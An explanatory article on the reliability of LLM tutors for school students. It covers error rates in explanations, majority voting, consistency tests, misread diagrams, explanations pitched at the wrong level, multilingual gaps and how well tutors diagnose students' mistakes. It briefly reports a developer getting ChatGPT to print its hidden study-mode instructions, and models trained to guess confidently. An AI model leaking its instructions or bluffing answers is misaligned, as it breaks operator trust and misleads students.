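# Reliability of LLM tutors for school-age students: accurate explanations, simulated historical figures and classroom fit

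## What an LLM tutor is and what it means for one to be reliable

An LLM tutor is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that a company, school or teacher has set up to help a student learn through conversation. They may do this by giving the model written instructions, training it further, or both. Students aged about 11 to 18 ask these tutors to explain photosynthesis or help with algebra homework, and in some history classes they question a simulated Abraham Lincoln. Below, "student" means a learner in this age range unless stated otherwise.

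Computer tutors are older than language models. AutoTutor, a conversational system from the early 2000s, worked well, but people had to write all its subject knowledge and feedback rules by hand, according to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on LLM tutoring. Today a single page of instructions is enough to make a fluent tutor for almost any school subject, but nobody has checked each line of what it will tell students.

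### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one fragment of text at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for each possible next fragment from the conversation so far, using what it learned in training on a very large body of text. The software picks a fragment, often with some randomness, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. *How do the Large Language Models powering Khanmigo work?*, a help page from Khan Academy, the American education nonprofit that runs the tutor Khanmigo, similarly describes the model as learning patterns and then predicting the most likely next words. No step in this basic process checks whether a sentence is true, but current models also write out intermediate reasoning and can use a calculator or a search engine, which removes many errors.

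False statements would appear even if the training text contained no errors at all, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Imagine a pile of plausible statements, half of them true and half false, and a judge who has to sort them. A model can serve as the judge: count a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model which sorts badly must also write falsehoods, at a rate of roughly

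rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes

minus correction terms that are small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. Birthdays are the clearest case. Nothing in a person's name gives away the date, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, the theory predicts false answers on at least 20% of birthdays, before any further training. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's own birthday, and asked it to answer only if it knew. Three tries produced three different dates, all wrong. Researchers usually call such a falsehood, which a model produces as if it were fact, a hallucination; "fabrication" is a plainer name for the same thing.

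Unlike a person's birthday, most material in a school syllabus, such as the textbook account of osmosis, appears many times in training text, so this argument gives little reason to expect errors about it. The argument applies much more strongly to obscure details, such as the contents of a letter by a minor general of the Thirty Years' War.

Further training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, but it often doesn't, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to how the usual tests are scored. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" always earns zero, so developers who optimise for these tests end up with models that guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that training on human ratings can reward confident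 wording whether or not the content is right. As a result, students can learn very little about whether a reply is true from how confident it sounds.

### The parts of a tutor

The model is only one part of a tutor, and a bad reply can start in any of the others.

The system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before the student writes anything. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes how the company built study mode, a tutoring setting in ChatGPT, using "custom system instructions" written with teachers and other specialists. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) got ChatGPT to print these instructions. They call for hints, questions, small steps and short replies. They also forbid doing the student's homework, which guards against answer leakage, where a tutor gives away the solution instead of guiding the student to it. A model does not always follow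 such instructions. OpenAI accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations" as a tradeoff of this method, and a student can switch study mode off in the middle of a conversation.

Retrieval means fetching passages from a chosen collection, such as a textbook, and giving them to the model to answer from. *Towards an Efficient, Customizable, and Accessible AI Tutor* (2025) describes a tutor that retrieves passages from a biology textbook by OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks. The search can fetch the wrong passage, or the model can misstate the right one, so the paper goes too far in describing retrieval as ensuring that answers rest on factual content. Even a faithful summary may be poor teaching for the student who asked. Adak and colleagues want researchers to test these stages separately.

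The interface determines what information the model receives. Khanmigo is built into Khan Academy's practice exercises, so the model receives the problem on the student's screen. A second component, the "math agent", checks the mathematics. According to AI for Education's *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education*, a summary of a talk about Khanmigo, the system sends calculations to an ordinary calculator program and adds the results to the conversation without showing them to the student.

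Small changes to these surrounding parts can substantially improve a tutor without a better language model. Khan Academy ran about 20 product tests on Khanmigo between October 2025 and April 2026. In one, engineers stopped the math agent from solving the rest of the problem and limited it to the work the student had already done. Khanmigo then gave away the answer half as often. In another, they added a summary of the student's recent right and wrong answers, and correct answers on the next problem rose by 3.4%.

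Human review, where it exists, mostly happens after the student has seen the reply. Khan Academy stores chat logs for parents to read and emails an adult when its moderation system flags a conversation. That system checks for breaches of community guidelines, so a wrong step in a fraction sum does not trigger an email.

### Chatbots, school products and simulated figures

Most students can use a general chatbot without a school's help. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version for ages 13 to 17 with study mode, quizzes, and reminders for students who seem to be taking a shortcut through an assignment. OpenAI intends it for use outside the classroom, so a teacher may not have chosen the topic or the method. The company estimates ages without verifying them, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026),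 so a student mistakenly estimated to be an adult may get the adult version.

School tutoring products, of which Khanmigo is the best known, combine a similar model with teaching material and adult oversight. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Sal Khan concedes that AI is not good at producing material to match curriculum standards on the fly, and says it works far better alongside lessons and problems that people wrote. However, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates children's media, warned in *Khanmigo* (2024), its review of an early version, that Khan Academy's reputation makes students less likely to check what the chatbot tells them.

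Other services give the model a persona, meaning a character it is told or trained to speak as, such as a historical figure or an expert. With SchoolAI's *Historic Figure Chatbot*, a teacher types in a name, students chat with the simulated figure, and the teacher can read every conversation. Correctness is harder to define for simulated figures, since the real Lincoln never said most of the sentences a simulated Lincoln produces.

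### Five meanings of "reliable"

Suppose a 12-year-old student writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The correct sum is 5/6, and 2/5 can't be right because it is smaller than 1/2, one of the numbers being added. A good tutor might ask which is bigger, 2/5 or 1/2, and then ask how the student got 2/5. A tutor could respond less well in at least five different ways.

| What "reliable" could mean | A reply that fails | What is wrong with it |
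|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Rewrites the fractions as 3/6 and 2/6, then adds them to get 5/12 | The sum is 5/6; adding the bottoms was the student's own mistake |
| True explanation | Gives 5/6, with the rule "add the bottoms to get the new top, multiply them to get the new bottom" | The rule works only if both tops are 1; for 2/3 + 1/4 it gives 7/12, and the sum is 11/12 |
| Correct diagnosis | Works out 5/6 properly, but tells the student: "You changed the bottoms to 6 and forgot to change the tops" | That mistake leads to 2/6, and the student wrote 2/5 |
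| Suitable level | Derives 5/6 from the definition of rational numbers as equivalence classes of pairs of integers | Every line is true and a 12-year-old can use none of it |
| Same quality on every try | Asks one student a good guiding question, then tells a classmate who typed 1/3 + 1/2 that 2/5 is correct | Each student sees one reply, so neither can notice the difference |

Anyone who marked only final answers would miss the false rule about tops and bottoms. Models do sometimes reach correct answers through invalid reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line gives the correct answer, x = 73. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses the strict standard needed to catch such errors, counting a whole solution as flawed if any step is invalid or unsupported,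 whatever the final answer. Explanation accuracy similarly means that every step and every reason is true. It arguably matters more than the accuracy of the final answer, because the student will reuse the method, not the answer, on the next problem.

Diagnosis means finding where the student's reasoning went wrong and which misconception lies behind it, which takes more than skill at arithmetic. Students can reach 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3 in different ways. One sees each fraction as two unrelated whole numbers and adds the tops and the bottoms. Another has carried over the rule for multiplying fractions, where it is correct to work on the tops and bottoms separately. A third may be picturing one goal from two shots and then one goal from three, which does make two from five, so this student has correctly answered a different question. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) applies the same observation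 by having a language model write out different lines of student reasoning that end in one wrong answer. Each contains a single slip, such as an ignored condition or a wrong formula, and the arithmetic is otherwise sound. A tutor that sees only "2/5" cannot tell these students apart, so it has to ask how they got the answer.

To explain things at the right level, a tutor needs some idea of who the student is. The study mode instructions that Willison published in July 2025 have the model ask for the student's grade and, if the student doesn't answer, aim its explanations at a 10th grader. An 11-year-old who ignores the question would get explanations meant for a 15- or 16-year-old.

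Consistency is the easiest of the five to overlook, because a single good reply looks like proof of ability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested it directly by giving 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, in families of four close variants. The models could solve nearly all the questions when given several tries, but their inconsistency was substantial. A model that had solved a question once could still fail when the researchers repeated it or slightly changed its superficial details. The models struggled most with basic visual perception, which is a problem for students who photograph their worksheets. The study did not test tutoring conversations, so its results don't carry over directly, but even rare failures add up over a long session. If 97% of a tutor's replies are sound and errors occur independently, a session of 20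 replies has about a 46% chance of containing at least one bad reply.

### From a good reply to a student who has learned something

A tutor could meet all five criteria and still teach students nothing, for instance because they copy its answers or never open it. Adak and colleagues sorted 88 studies of conversational LLM tutoring into a five-rung evidence ladder, based on the strongest claim about learners that each study supports.

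| Level | What the study shows | Studies whose strongest evidence is here | Studies at this level or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | How a component or a single response performs | 12 | 88 |
| E2 | Quality of the teaching, as people or programs judge it | 49 | 76 |
| E3 | Effects on what happens next in the task or conversation | 17 | 27 |
| E4 | Learning gains in real learners | 9 | 10 |
| E5 | Transfer or delayed retention | 1 | 1 |

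Transfer is success on new material the student did not practise with the tutor, and retention is what the student still knows weeks or months later. The only study at the top is a 2026 experiment on mathematics practice by Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues.

Adak and colleagues write that the table's percentages are "not failure rates", because many of the 78 studies (out of 88) that did not measure learning never set out to do so. A paper on simulated students, for example, may have no reason to test real ones. The counts cover the literature that Adak and colleagues gathered from major venues and by following citations up to 31 August 2026. The levels are not a ranking of study quality, and a careful E2 study can be better work than a weak E4 one. Studies at E4 measured learning but did not necessarily find that the tutor improved it. One of the ten found more engagement but no significant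 short-term advantage over reading, and another concerned university-level mathematics.

Of the 62 studies that gave their tutor an explicit teaching strategy, and so came closer to claiming effectiveness, 10 measured human learning. Diagnosis was less common than a teaching strategy. Of all 88 studies, 20 explicitly estimated the learner's knowledge, misconceptions, goals or feelings, and 14 used that estimate to choose what the tutor did next. Including such a component doesn't show that it works, a distinction the survey draws throughout.

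### Terms for reading the trials

In a randomised trial, researchers assign students by chance to conditions such as a tutor or the usual worksheet. This tends to even out other differences between the groups, so researchers can attribute a gap in later scores to the condition. School trials often assign whole classes, which leaves more uncertainty than assigning the same number of students individually.

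The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of offering a tool, measured across everyone offered it, including those who don't use it. If a school offers a tutor to 1,000 students, and it raises the scores of the 200 who use it by 10 points but doesn't change the others' scores, the intention-to-treat effect is 2 points. A head teacher deciding whether to buy the tutor needs this figure. The 10-point gain applies only to users, and comparing them with non-users is a poor way to estimate it because keen students are more likely to log in.

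Researchers often report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread, so that results from different tests can be compared on one scale. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. By convention, a result is statistically significant when that range excludes zero. A wide range that includes zero leaves open whether the tutor has an effect.

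Companies more often run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Khan Academy adopts a change to Khanmigo when its testing software puts the probability of an improvement above 95% and no safeguard measure gets worse. Students in both groups have the tutor, so these tests cannot show what they would have learned without it. The main outcome is whether a student then solves the next problem on the same skill, in the same session, without help. Khan Academy calls this a direct measure of "independent learning transfer", but by the stricter definition above it is neither transfer nor retention, because the student practised the same skill only minutes earlier.

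## Marking the explanations: how often they are right and pitched at the right level

Researchers can have people who know the subject mark a tutor's explanations before any student sees them. This work began with middle-school mathematics, and the first results were poor.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4 on middle-school mathematics

Students who get stuck on ASSISTments, an American homework platform, can ask for a written explanation. People have to write each one. *Comparing Different Approaches to Generating Mathematics Explanations Using Large Language Models* tested two ways of generating them with GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT.

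In the first, GPT-3 summarised chats in which human tutors had helped students with a problem. Experts accepted 26 of the 57 resulting explanations. They rejected 17 for wrong mathematics and 14 because the text wasn't really an explanation. In the second, the researchers gave GPT-3 several similar problems with teachers' explanations, then a new problem with its answer, and had it write the explanation. Only 6 of 33 were acceptable. Another 26 contained wrong mathematics, even though the right answer was in the prompt.

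The paper gives the success rates as 43% and 10%. Both rates are based on 61 problems, but the researchers dropped 28 of these from the second test because they were not purely text. The second rate was 18% on the problems GPT-3 attempted.

GPT-4 did far better. *Can Large Language Models Generate Middle School Mathematics Explanations* reports that 31 of 33 explanations were valid when the test was repeated in June 2023. The researchers then drew 100 text problems at random from ASSISTments and put the accepted answers in the prompt, and 96 explanations passed. The other four reached the correct answer but had faulty wording or used a different method from the one the problem asked for, so checking only final answers would have missed these faults.

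Ten raters with a strong mathematics background also scored these explanations from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4's explanations averaged 4.3 and the teachers' averaged 3.7. The raters liked GPT-4's clear steps, but later said they had not rigorously checked every explanation for mathematical errors. Their ratings are therefore only weak evidence that the explanations were correct, though better evidence that they were pleasant to read.

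Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tested an early version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. They gave it problems based on free algebra and statistics textbooks, without the answers, and kept each reply as a possible hint. Six undergraduates from a team that writes tutoring material checked whether the answer and the working were correct, and they agreed almost perfectly. About 32% of the hints failed, all with both a wrong answer and wrong working.

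| Subject | Problems | Failed on one try | Failed after a vote among ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 24 | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 15 | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 11 | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 24 | 29% | 13% |

With so few problems per subject, the differences between the single-try rates mean little. The improvement in the last column is much larger and came without any change to the model.

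### What a majority vote can fix

Pardos and Bhandari got the improvement from self-consistency, in which the software asks the model the same question several times and keeps the most common final answer. Correct solutions tend to agree with each other more than incorrect ones do, because there are many ways to get a calculation wrong.

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 80% of the time, and that the tries are independent, meaning that an error on one try makes an error on the next no more likely. With five tries, the chance that at least three are right is the sum of

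- exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.205
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 0.410
- all five right: 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328

The factors 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which tries are right. The total is about 0.94, so the vote cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6%.

The weak point is independence. A model's 80% is normally an average over many problems, and the same average can hide very different patterns:

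| How the 80% comes about | Correct after a vote among five |
|---|---|
| 80% chance on every problem | 94% |
| Always right on half the problems, 60% chance on the other half | 84% |
| Always right on 80% of the problems, always wrong on the rest | 80% |

In the last row, voting doesn't help because all five tries at a problem produce the same mistake. A model that confuses "independent events" with "events that cannot both happen", a common mistake in probability, will tend to do so on every try. If ChatGPT's errors were more often repeated in statistics than in algebra, that would explain why voting nearly eliminated the errors in algebra but left 13% in statistics.

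In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured how often models repeat their errors by running eight open models eight times each on 1,171 problems, mostly in mathematics and science. One of them, Qwen3, can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first, so the two modes could be compared in the same model. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the larger Qwen3 was wrong less often with reasoning on, but two wrong answers to the same problem matched 49% of the time, compared with 30% with reasoning off.

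On the same mathematics problems, voting over eight tries instead of using one removed about a quarter of the errors, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. In the idealised calculation above, five tries removed about 70%. Voting therefore helps, but far less than it would if the errors were independent, and a model that gives the same answer eight times may well be wrong.

The errors that survive a vote may also be especially bad for a tutor to make. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) distinguishes errors that recur however the question is phrased from random errors, which come and go. Most errors recurred on TruthfulQA, a test built around common myths and misconceptions, while a much larger share were random on a medical test. A student is unlikely to question a popular misconception, and asking again probably won't expose it.

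Voting on final answers also leaves the steps unchecked. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models with Self-Consistency-Based Hallucination Detection* (2025) extends the comparison to intermediate steps, which at least addresses that problem. It is less clear what software would tally in an explanation of the causes of the First World War.

### Mathematics, science and history since 2025

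The 32% error rate is for a 2022 model. The best current models are far more accurate on school-level text problems, but it is harder to say how often their explanations contain a false step, because much of the recent marking covers university work or was done by another model.

*Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) reports using GPT-5 to check 1,000 tutor replies for false statements, such as a number miscopied from the problem or a step the student never wrote. GPT-5 gave its own replies high scores and the open models considerably lower ones. The paper acknowledges that self-marking might have inflated GPT-5's score, though the gap could also be real. About half the replies from SocraticLM, a model trained to ask guiding questions, were factually correct. Even that figure makes SocraticLM look more reliable than it is, because it often asked generic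 questions that left little room for error.

In the same test, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made the fewest false statements when its prompt included the correct solution and whether the student was right. A tutor attached to a set of exercises can be given both, but a general chatbot helping with a photographed worksheet has to work them out itself.

LLMs seem to make more mistakes in feedback on wrong answers than in feedback on correct ones. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) checked a model's feedback on a university statistics mock exam and found errors in 7.0% of it. The error rate was about 11% when the student's answer was wrong and under 3% when it was right. This is a problem for a tutor, because the students who most need feedback get the least reliable feedback. The errors ranged from single wrong words to false explanations of statistical concepts. In 30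 cases out of 167, the model had assumed the wrong scale for a variable in a regression, so many students could have received the same false correction.

LLMs have improved quickly at physics. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025), a university teacher's account of successive models, describes GPT-3.5 as barely able to pass an introductory course and unreliable at reading graphics. GPT-4o scored higher on tests of physics concepts than the average undergraduate who had taken such a course. GPT-5 set up the algebra first and checked its results, whereas novices tend to plug numbers into formulas straight away.

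Results were more mixed in ordinary use. *Help or Hype?* (2025) examined students' exchanges with ChatGPT about motion problems. ChatGPT's most common errors were assuming the wrong direction for acceleration and misusing the equations for vertical motion to find a time. Beginners often make the same errors. A ball thrown upwards accelerates downwards throughout its flight, including at the top, and a student who is unsure of this could easily accept a reply with the wrong sign. ChatGPT generally gave better answers when students asked what something meant.

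The best recent evidence on history comes from the matura, the Polish school-leaving exam. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models the official papers from 2023 to 2025, which include short answers and long essays. The models scored near the maximum but did consistently worse on Polish history than on world history, and their ranking changed with the type of task and source. This is roughly what Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts would predict, since training text probably covers Polish history less. A tutor's good record on the French Revolution is therefore weak evidence that it will explain the Polish uprising of 1863 well. National and local history take up much of a school syllabus, so a high overall exam score can overstate how reliable a tutor will be in a particular classroom.

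### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* measured consistency by running each question six times and scoring the models in several ways, on both single questions and whole families of four variants.

| Test | Five best models |
|---|---|
| One try at one question | 96% to 98% correct |
| At least one success in sixteen tries across a family | 100% |
| All sixteen tries correct, four at each question | 86% on average, from 81% to 92% |

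The first figure is very good. People with only pen and paper got 91% of the comparable questions right on one try, but the researchers didn't test whether people could succeed sixteen times in a row.

The third figure also shows that errors are far from independent. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors spread evenly and at random, would get all sixteen tries right only about 60% of the time. The top five managed 86% because their errors cluster on particular questions. Most students asking most questions are therefore less likely to get a wrong answer than the independent calculation suggests, but there are a few questions that the model repeatedly gets wrong.

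Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall on the sixteen-try test came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, so asking again or taking a vote would not have helped. A second chatbot is not a fully independent check, because models from different companies often failed on the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant but mostly solved the other three.

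In 8% of wrong answers, the question had a changed detail, and the model either solved the well-known form of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. A teacher who alters a textbook problem so that students can't look up the answer might trigger this error. Smaller models sometimes derived the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

Reliability depends heavily on the choice of model and settings. The weakest model in the main comparison, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, got all sixteen tries right only 19% of the time. Strong models also did worse with less reasoning. On the mathematical and symbolic questions, GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model overall, fell from 98% at its highest reasoning effort to 57% at low effort. A company that sets its tutor to reply quickly and cheaply could therefore get a much less reliable tutor than the headline scores suggest.

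These percentages don't show how often models make mistakes on homework, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. This makes the set harder for models than ordinary school questions would be. The models also had no calculator or search tool, which many LLM tutors have.

### Diagrams and graphs

Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, where 58% of the questions included images. The largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In 40% of the cases the researchers examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

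School work depends on the same skills, such as reading coordinates off a graph, following a current around a circuit, checking which way a force arrow points and counting the squares under a curve. A graph reading that is off by one may look plausible, and the result can then be wrong even if every later step is valid.

More reasoning doesn't help much on vision questions. When the researchers moved Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort, its score on the sixteen-try test rose only from 67% to 70% on vision questions, compared with a rise from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic ones. This makes sense if the model misreads the picture at the start, since careful algebra can't correct a point placed at (3, 4) instead of (3, 5).

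Teachers may also find these failures hard to predict. People were most accurate on the vision questions and less so on logic and mathematics, while the models showed the reverse order. A teacher who sees a tutor complete a difficult proof could reasonably but wrongly assume that it can read a bar chart.

The study doesn't show how often models misread school diagrams, because only 7 of its 136 families were about graphs and charts, and many of its pictures were AI-generated scenes. The older marking studies left images out. Pardos and Bhandari used only problems without figures, since ChatGPT could not yet read figures. The GPT-3 researchers dropped 28 of the 61 problems on which students had asked a human tutor for help, so text-only tests can miss a large part of what students need explained. A student can type in the values from a graph instead, but reading the graph is often the point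 of the exercise.

### Explanations for the wrong reader

Teachers in the GPT-3 study complained that the model's summaries used terms students might not know, a sign that explanations could be pitched at the wrong level. *ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this problem directly, using questions such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?"

GPT-4 generated about 30,000 "why" questions from 50 examples, and the researchers removed duplicates and overly specialised questions. This left 13,392 questions, 6,217 in science, technology and mathematics and 7,175 in other fields such as law, history and sociology. The researchers then asked four language models to write three explanations for each question, for readers with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate-school education. People judged only the explanations written by the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

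In the first human study, adults acting as educators read a question and one explanation, without being told the intended reader, and chose the level they thought the explanation suited. The study covered 400 questions at all three levels. Three adults rated each explanation, and the majority decided its level. The chosen level matched the intended one about 50% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing, so GPT-4 had adjusted its explanations to some extent, but not very well. Raters thought most of the explanations suited high-school readers, whatever the intended level.

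For comparison, the researchers collected explanations from the web for 40 of the questions, looking in forums that favour simple answers for the elementary level and in research papers for the graduate level. Raters matched 79% of these to the right level. The comparison is fairly demanding because the researchers searched for good examples of each level and discussed which to keep, and 40 questions is a small sample. Still, it shows that the raters could tell the levels apart when the texts differed enough.

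The second study tested whether readers learned anything from the explanations. The participants were adults whose highest education was elementary school, high school, or a graduate degree in physics or psychology. Each saw an explanation at a randomly chosen level and said whether it contained a concept new to them and, if so, whether it connected to what they already knew. If nothing was new, they got the next level up. If something was new but didn't connect, they got the next level down. An explanation counted as informative only if it was both new and connected. Five people in each group answered each of 40 questions.

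The web explanations were about 20% more informative than GPT-4's, in relative terms. Physics graduates did worst with GPT-4, judging an explanation both informative and written for their level in only 19% of their responses. The researchers had picked GPT-4 explanations that raters in the first study had placed at the intended level, so the comparison used some of GPT-4's better work.

Simple measurements of the text help to explain the mismatch.

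| Intended reader of GPT-4's explanation | Sentences | Words per sentence | Words outside the 2,000 most common | Reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school | 4.6 | 18.4 | 43% | 54 |
| High school | 7.1 | 19.2 | 49% | 46 |
| Graduate school | 8.5 | 20.0 | 55% | 35 |
| No level given | 5.1 | 19.4 | 50% | 41 |

Reading ease here is the Flesch score, which software computes from word and sentence length. Higher scores mean easier text. A score of 54 usually corresponds to about grades 10 to 12, but these explanations were for readers with no more than a grade 4 education. GPT-4 adapted mostly by writing less and using somewhat more common words, while its sentences stayed nearly the same length. The other three models showed similar overlap between levels.

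A reading score is a crude measure. The word "photosynthesis" makes a text score as harder even if the class has spent a week on it, and short words can express an idea too hard for a 12-year-old. But in this study the score correlated with the levels people chose.

The 50% figure is less informative than it looks for students aged 11 to 18, because nearly all of them fall into a single category. The elementary level stopped at about grade 4, when children are around 10, and the high-school level ran up to about the second year of university. An explanation could therefore count as a match and still be several years too advanced. The raters were also adults, who either imagined a reader or judged for themselves, and they couldn't ask follow-up questions as a student can. Newer models may well do better, but the result is a reason to doubt that a tutor will get the level right just because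 a student has told it their grade, as ChatGPT's study mode prompts students to do.

### Other languages

Most of this marking was done on English text. Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education*, compared English with six other languages. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on teaching tasks that a program could score in the same way in every language. In one, the model chose which of four misconceptions lay behind a student's wrong answer. In another, it chose the right feedback. In a third, it tutored a weaker model that was playing a student. The averages over these three tasks and all six models were:

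| Language | Average score |
|---|---|
| English | 70.9% |
| Ukrainian | 67.8% |
| Arabic | 67.4% |
| Farsi | 66.2% |
| Hindi | 63.1% |
| Czech | 55.3% |
| Telugu | 49.7% |

Accuracy differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o picked the right misconception at least 94% of the time in every language, but this test was easy because the three wrong options came at random from other questions. For example, when a student had given 4 as the lowest common multiple of 8 and 4, the correct option was that the student had confused factors with multiples, and one of the wrong options was about expanding brackets. Choosing feedback was much harder. Even in English, GPT-4o chose correctly only 53% of the time, and the models often picked the feedback meant for a student who had answered correctly, because it contained the most information.

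Scores for tutoring conversations varied most across languages. Gupta and colleagues scored how often the simulated student reached the right answer, with a penalty when the tutor gave the answer away first. GPT-4o scored 95% in English and 91% in Ukrainian, but 50% in Telugu and 44% in Czech. The low Czech score is surprising because there is plenty of Czech text online. The researchers read the Czech conversations and found distracting switches between formal and informal speech. They suspect that classroom Czech is rare online.

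Part of the gap may come from the translations and the simulated student rather than the tutor. The researchers machine-translated the questions and found the translations harder to follow than the English originals. The weaker model playing the student also had to work in each language. Comparisons between models in the same language are safer, since every model got the same translation. On the Telugu misconception task, GPT-4o scored 95% and Command-A 86%, so the translation was good enough for at least one model to do well.

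All six models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform in Telugu or Czech. Adak and colleagues still list as an open question whether a tutor's behaviour, including its diagnosis and its refusal to give away answers, stays the same when the language changes. A school can't answer that question by testing only the English version.

In the same experiment, models usually did better when their system prompts were in English, even when the question and the student's answer were in another language. On the Telugu misconception task, Mistral Large scored 90% with English instructions and 36% with Telugu ones. The translated instructions may have read unnaturally, so a native speaker's version might do better. Still, a developer who translates a working English prompt should test the tutor again before students use it.

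## Tests of how tutors respond to a student's mistake

A correct explanation can still be a poor reply to a student's mistake. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 who asks whether x is 2. A tutor could correctly reply that x is 5 and show every step, but the student would have nothing left to work out. If the tutor asked the student to put 2 into the equation, the student would get 11 instead of 20 and have a reason to look again.

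To solve the equation, a model only has to find x. To teach from the mistake, it has to:

1. read the student's work and notice that something is wrong
2. find the first wrong step
3. infer the misconception behind it
4. choose a move, such as a question, a hint or a simpler example
5. word it so that the student knows what to do next but still has to do it.

A tutor that misidentifies the step where the student went wrong will probably ask an unhelpful question, even if the question is well phrased. Holding back the answer also goes against most models' training. Adak and colleagues point out that a model trained to be correct will usually give the full solution.

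### Finding the mistake

Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) tested several of these abilities separately in *MathTutorBench*, mostly on school-level word problems. To test whether models could find mistakes, they used 2,004 solutions, half of them wrong, from a collection built on simulated students' work. The models date from 2024 and include LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini tuned for teaching.

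| Model | Solves the problem | Tells wrong solutions from right ones (F1) | Names the first wrong step | Reaches the right answer after seeing a student's wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 0.67 | 37% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 0.71 | 56% | 19% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 0.75 | 57% | 74% |

F1 combines the share of flagged solutions that were really wrong with the share of wrong solutions that the model flagged. A perfect score is 1, but a program that called every solution wrong would get 0.67 here. The test of naming the wrong step seems to use the same solutions, in which case a program that always answered "no mistake" would score about 50%. The models were therefore not much better than these crude rules, and GPT-4o was worse at naming the wrong step than the program that always answered "no mistake".

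GPT-4o usually reached the right answer even after seeing a wrong one, so its problem was not a lack of mathematical ability. Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, solved 91% of problems on its own but only 19% when the conversation contained a student's wrong answer, so the student's reasoning may have misled it.

*Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) reports how the organisers marked replies to students' mathematics mistakes by hand, using a scheme from *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (2024). The replies came from human tutors and seven language models, including GPT-4. Of the 1,547 replies in the test set, 83% at least partly identified that there was a mistake, but only 66% at least partly showed where it was.

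Newer models do better, though it is hard to say by how much. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* used two automatic judges to assess the GPT-5 replies that contained no false statements. GPT-5, judging its own replies, rated 81% as clearly locating the mistake. LoMTL, a small model trained for this kind of assessment, rated 66% as doing so.

*EduFair-Bench* (2026) gives a tutor credit for a question only if it targets the student's actual error. "Can you go through your steps again?" earns no credit, because a tutor could send it to any student without having found the mistake.

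### Working out what the student was thinking

One problem in the BEA test set shows why a tutor needs to do more than find the wrong line in a student's solution. Pat has 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies for 7 people, and each person gets the same number of each dessert. The student added up the desserts, divided by 7 to get 18 per person, and concluded that everyone gets 6 of each kind. That would take 42 brownies, but Pat has only 21.

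When a tutor suggested handling each dessert separately, the student correctly got 6 cookies, 9 pieces of candy and 3 brownies, but then rejected this answer because the three numbers differed. The student had read "the same number of each dessert" as meaning that everyone gets as many cookies as brownies.

Most tutors missed this. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the student that the shares would be unequal. GPT-4 praised the student and stated the final answer. The human expert replied that the answer should be 18. The organisers judged that none of the eight replies gave useful guidance or a clear next step. The problem's ambiguous wording makes it an unusually hard case, but homework also contains ambiguous questions.

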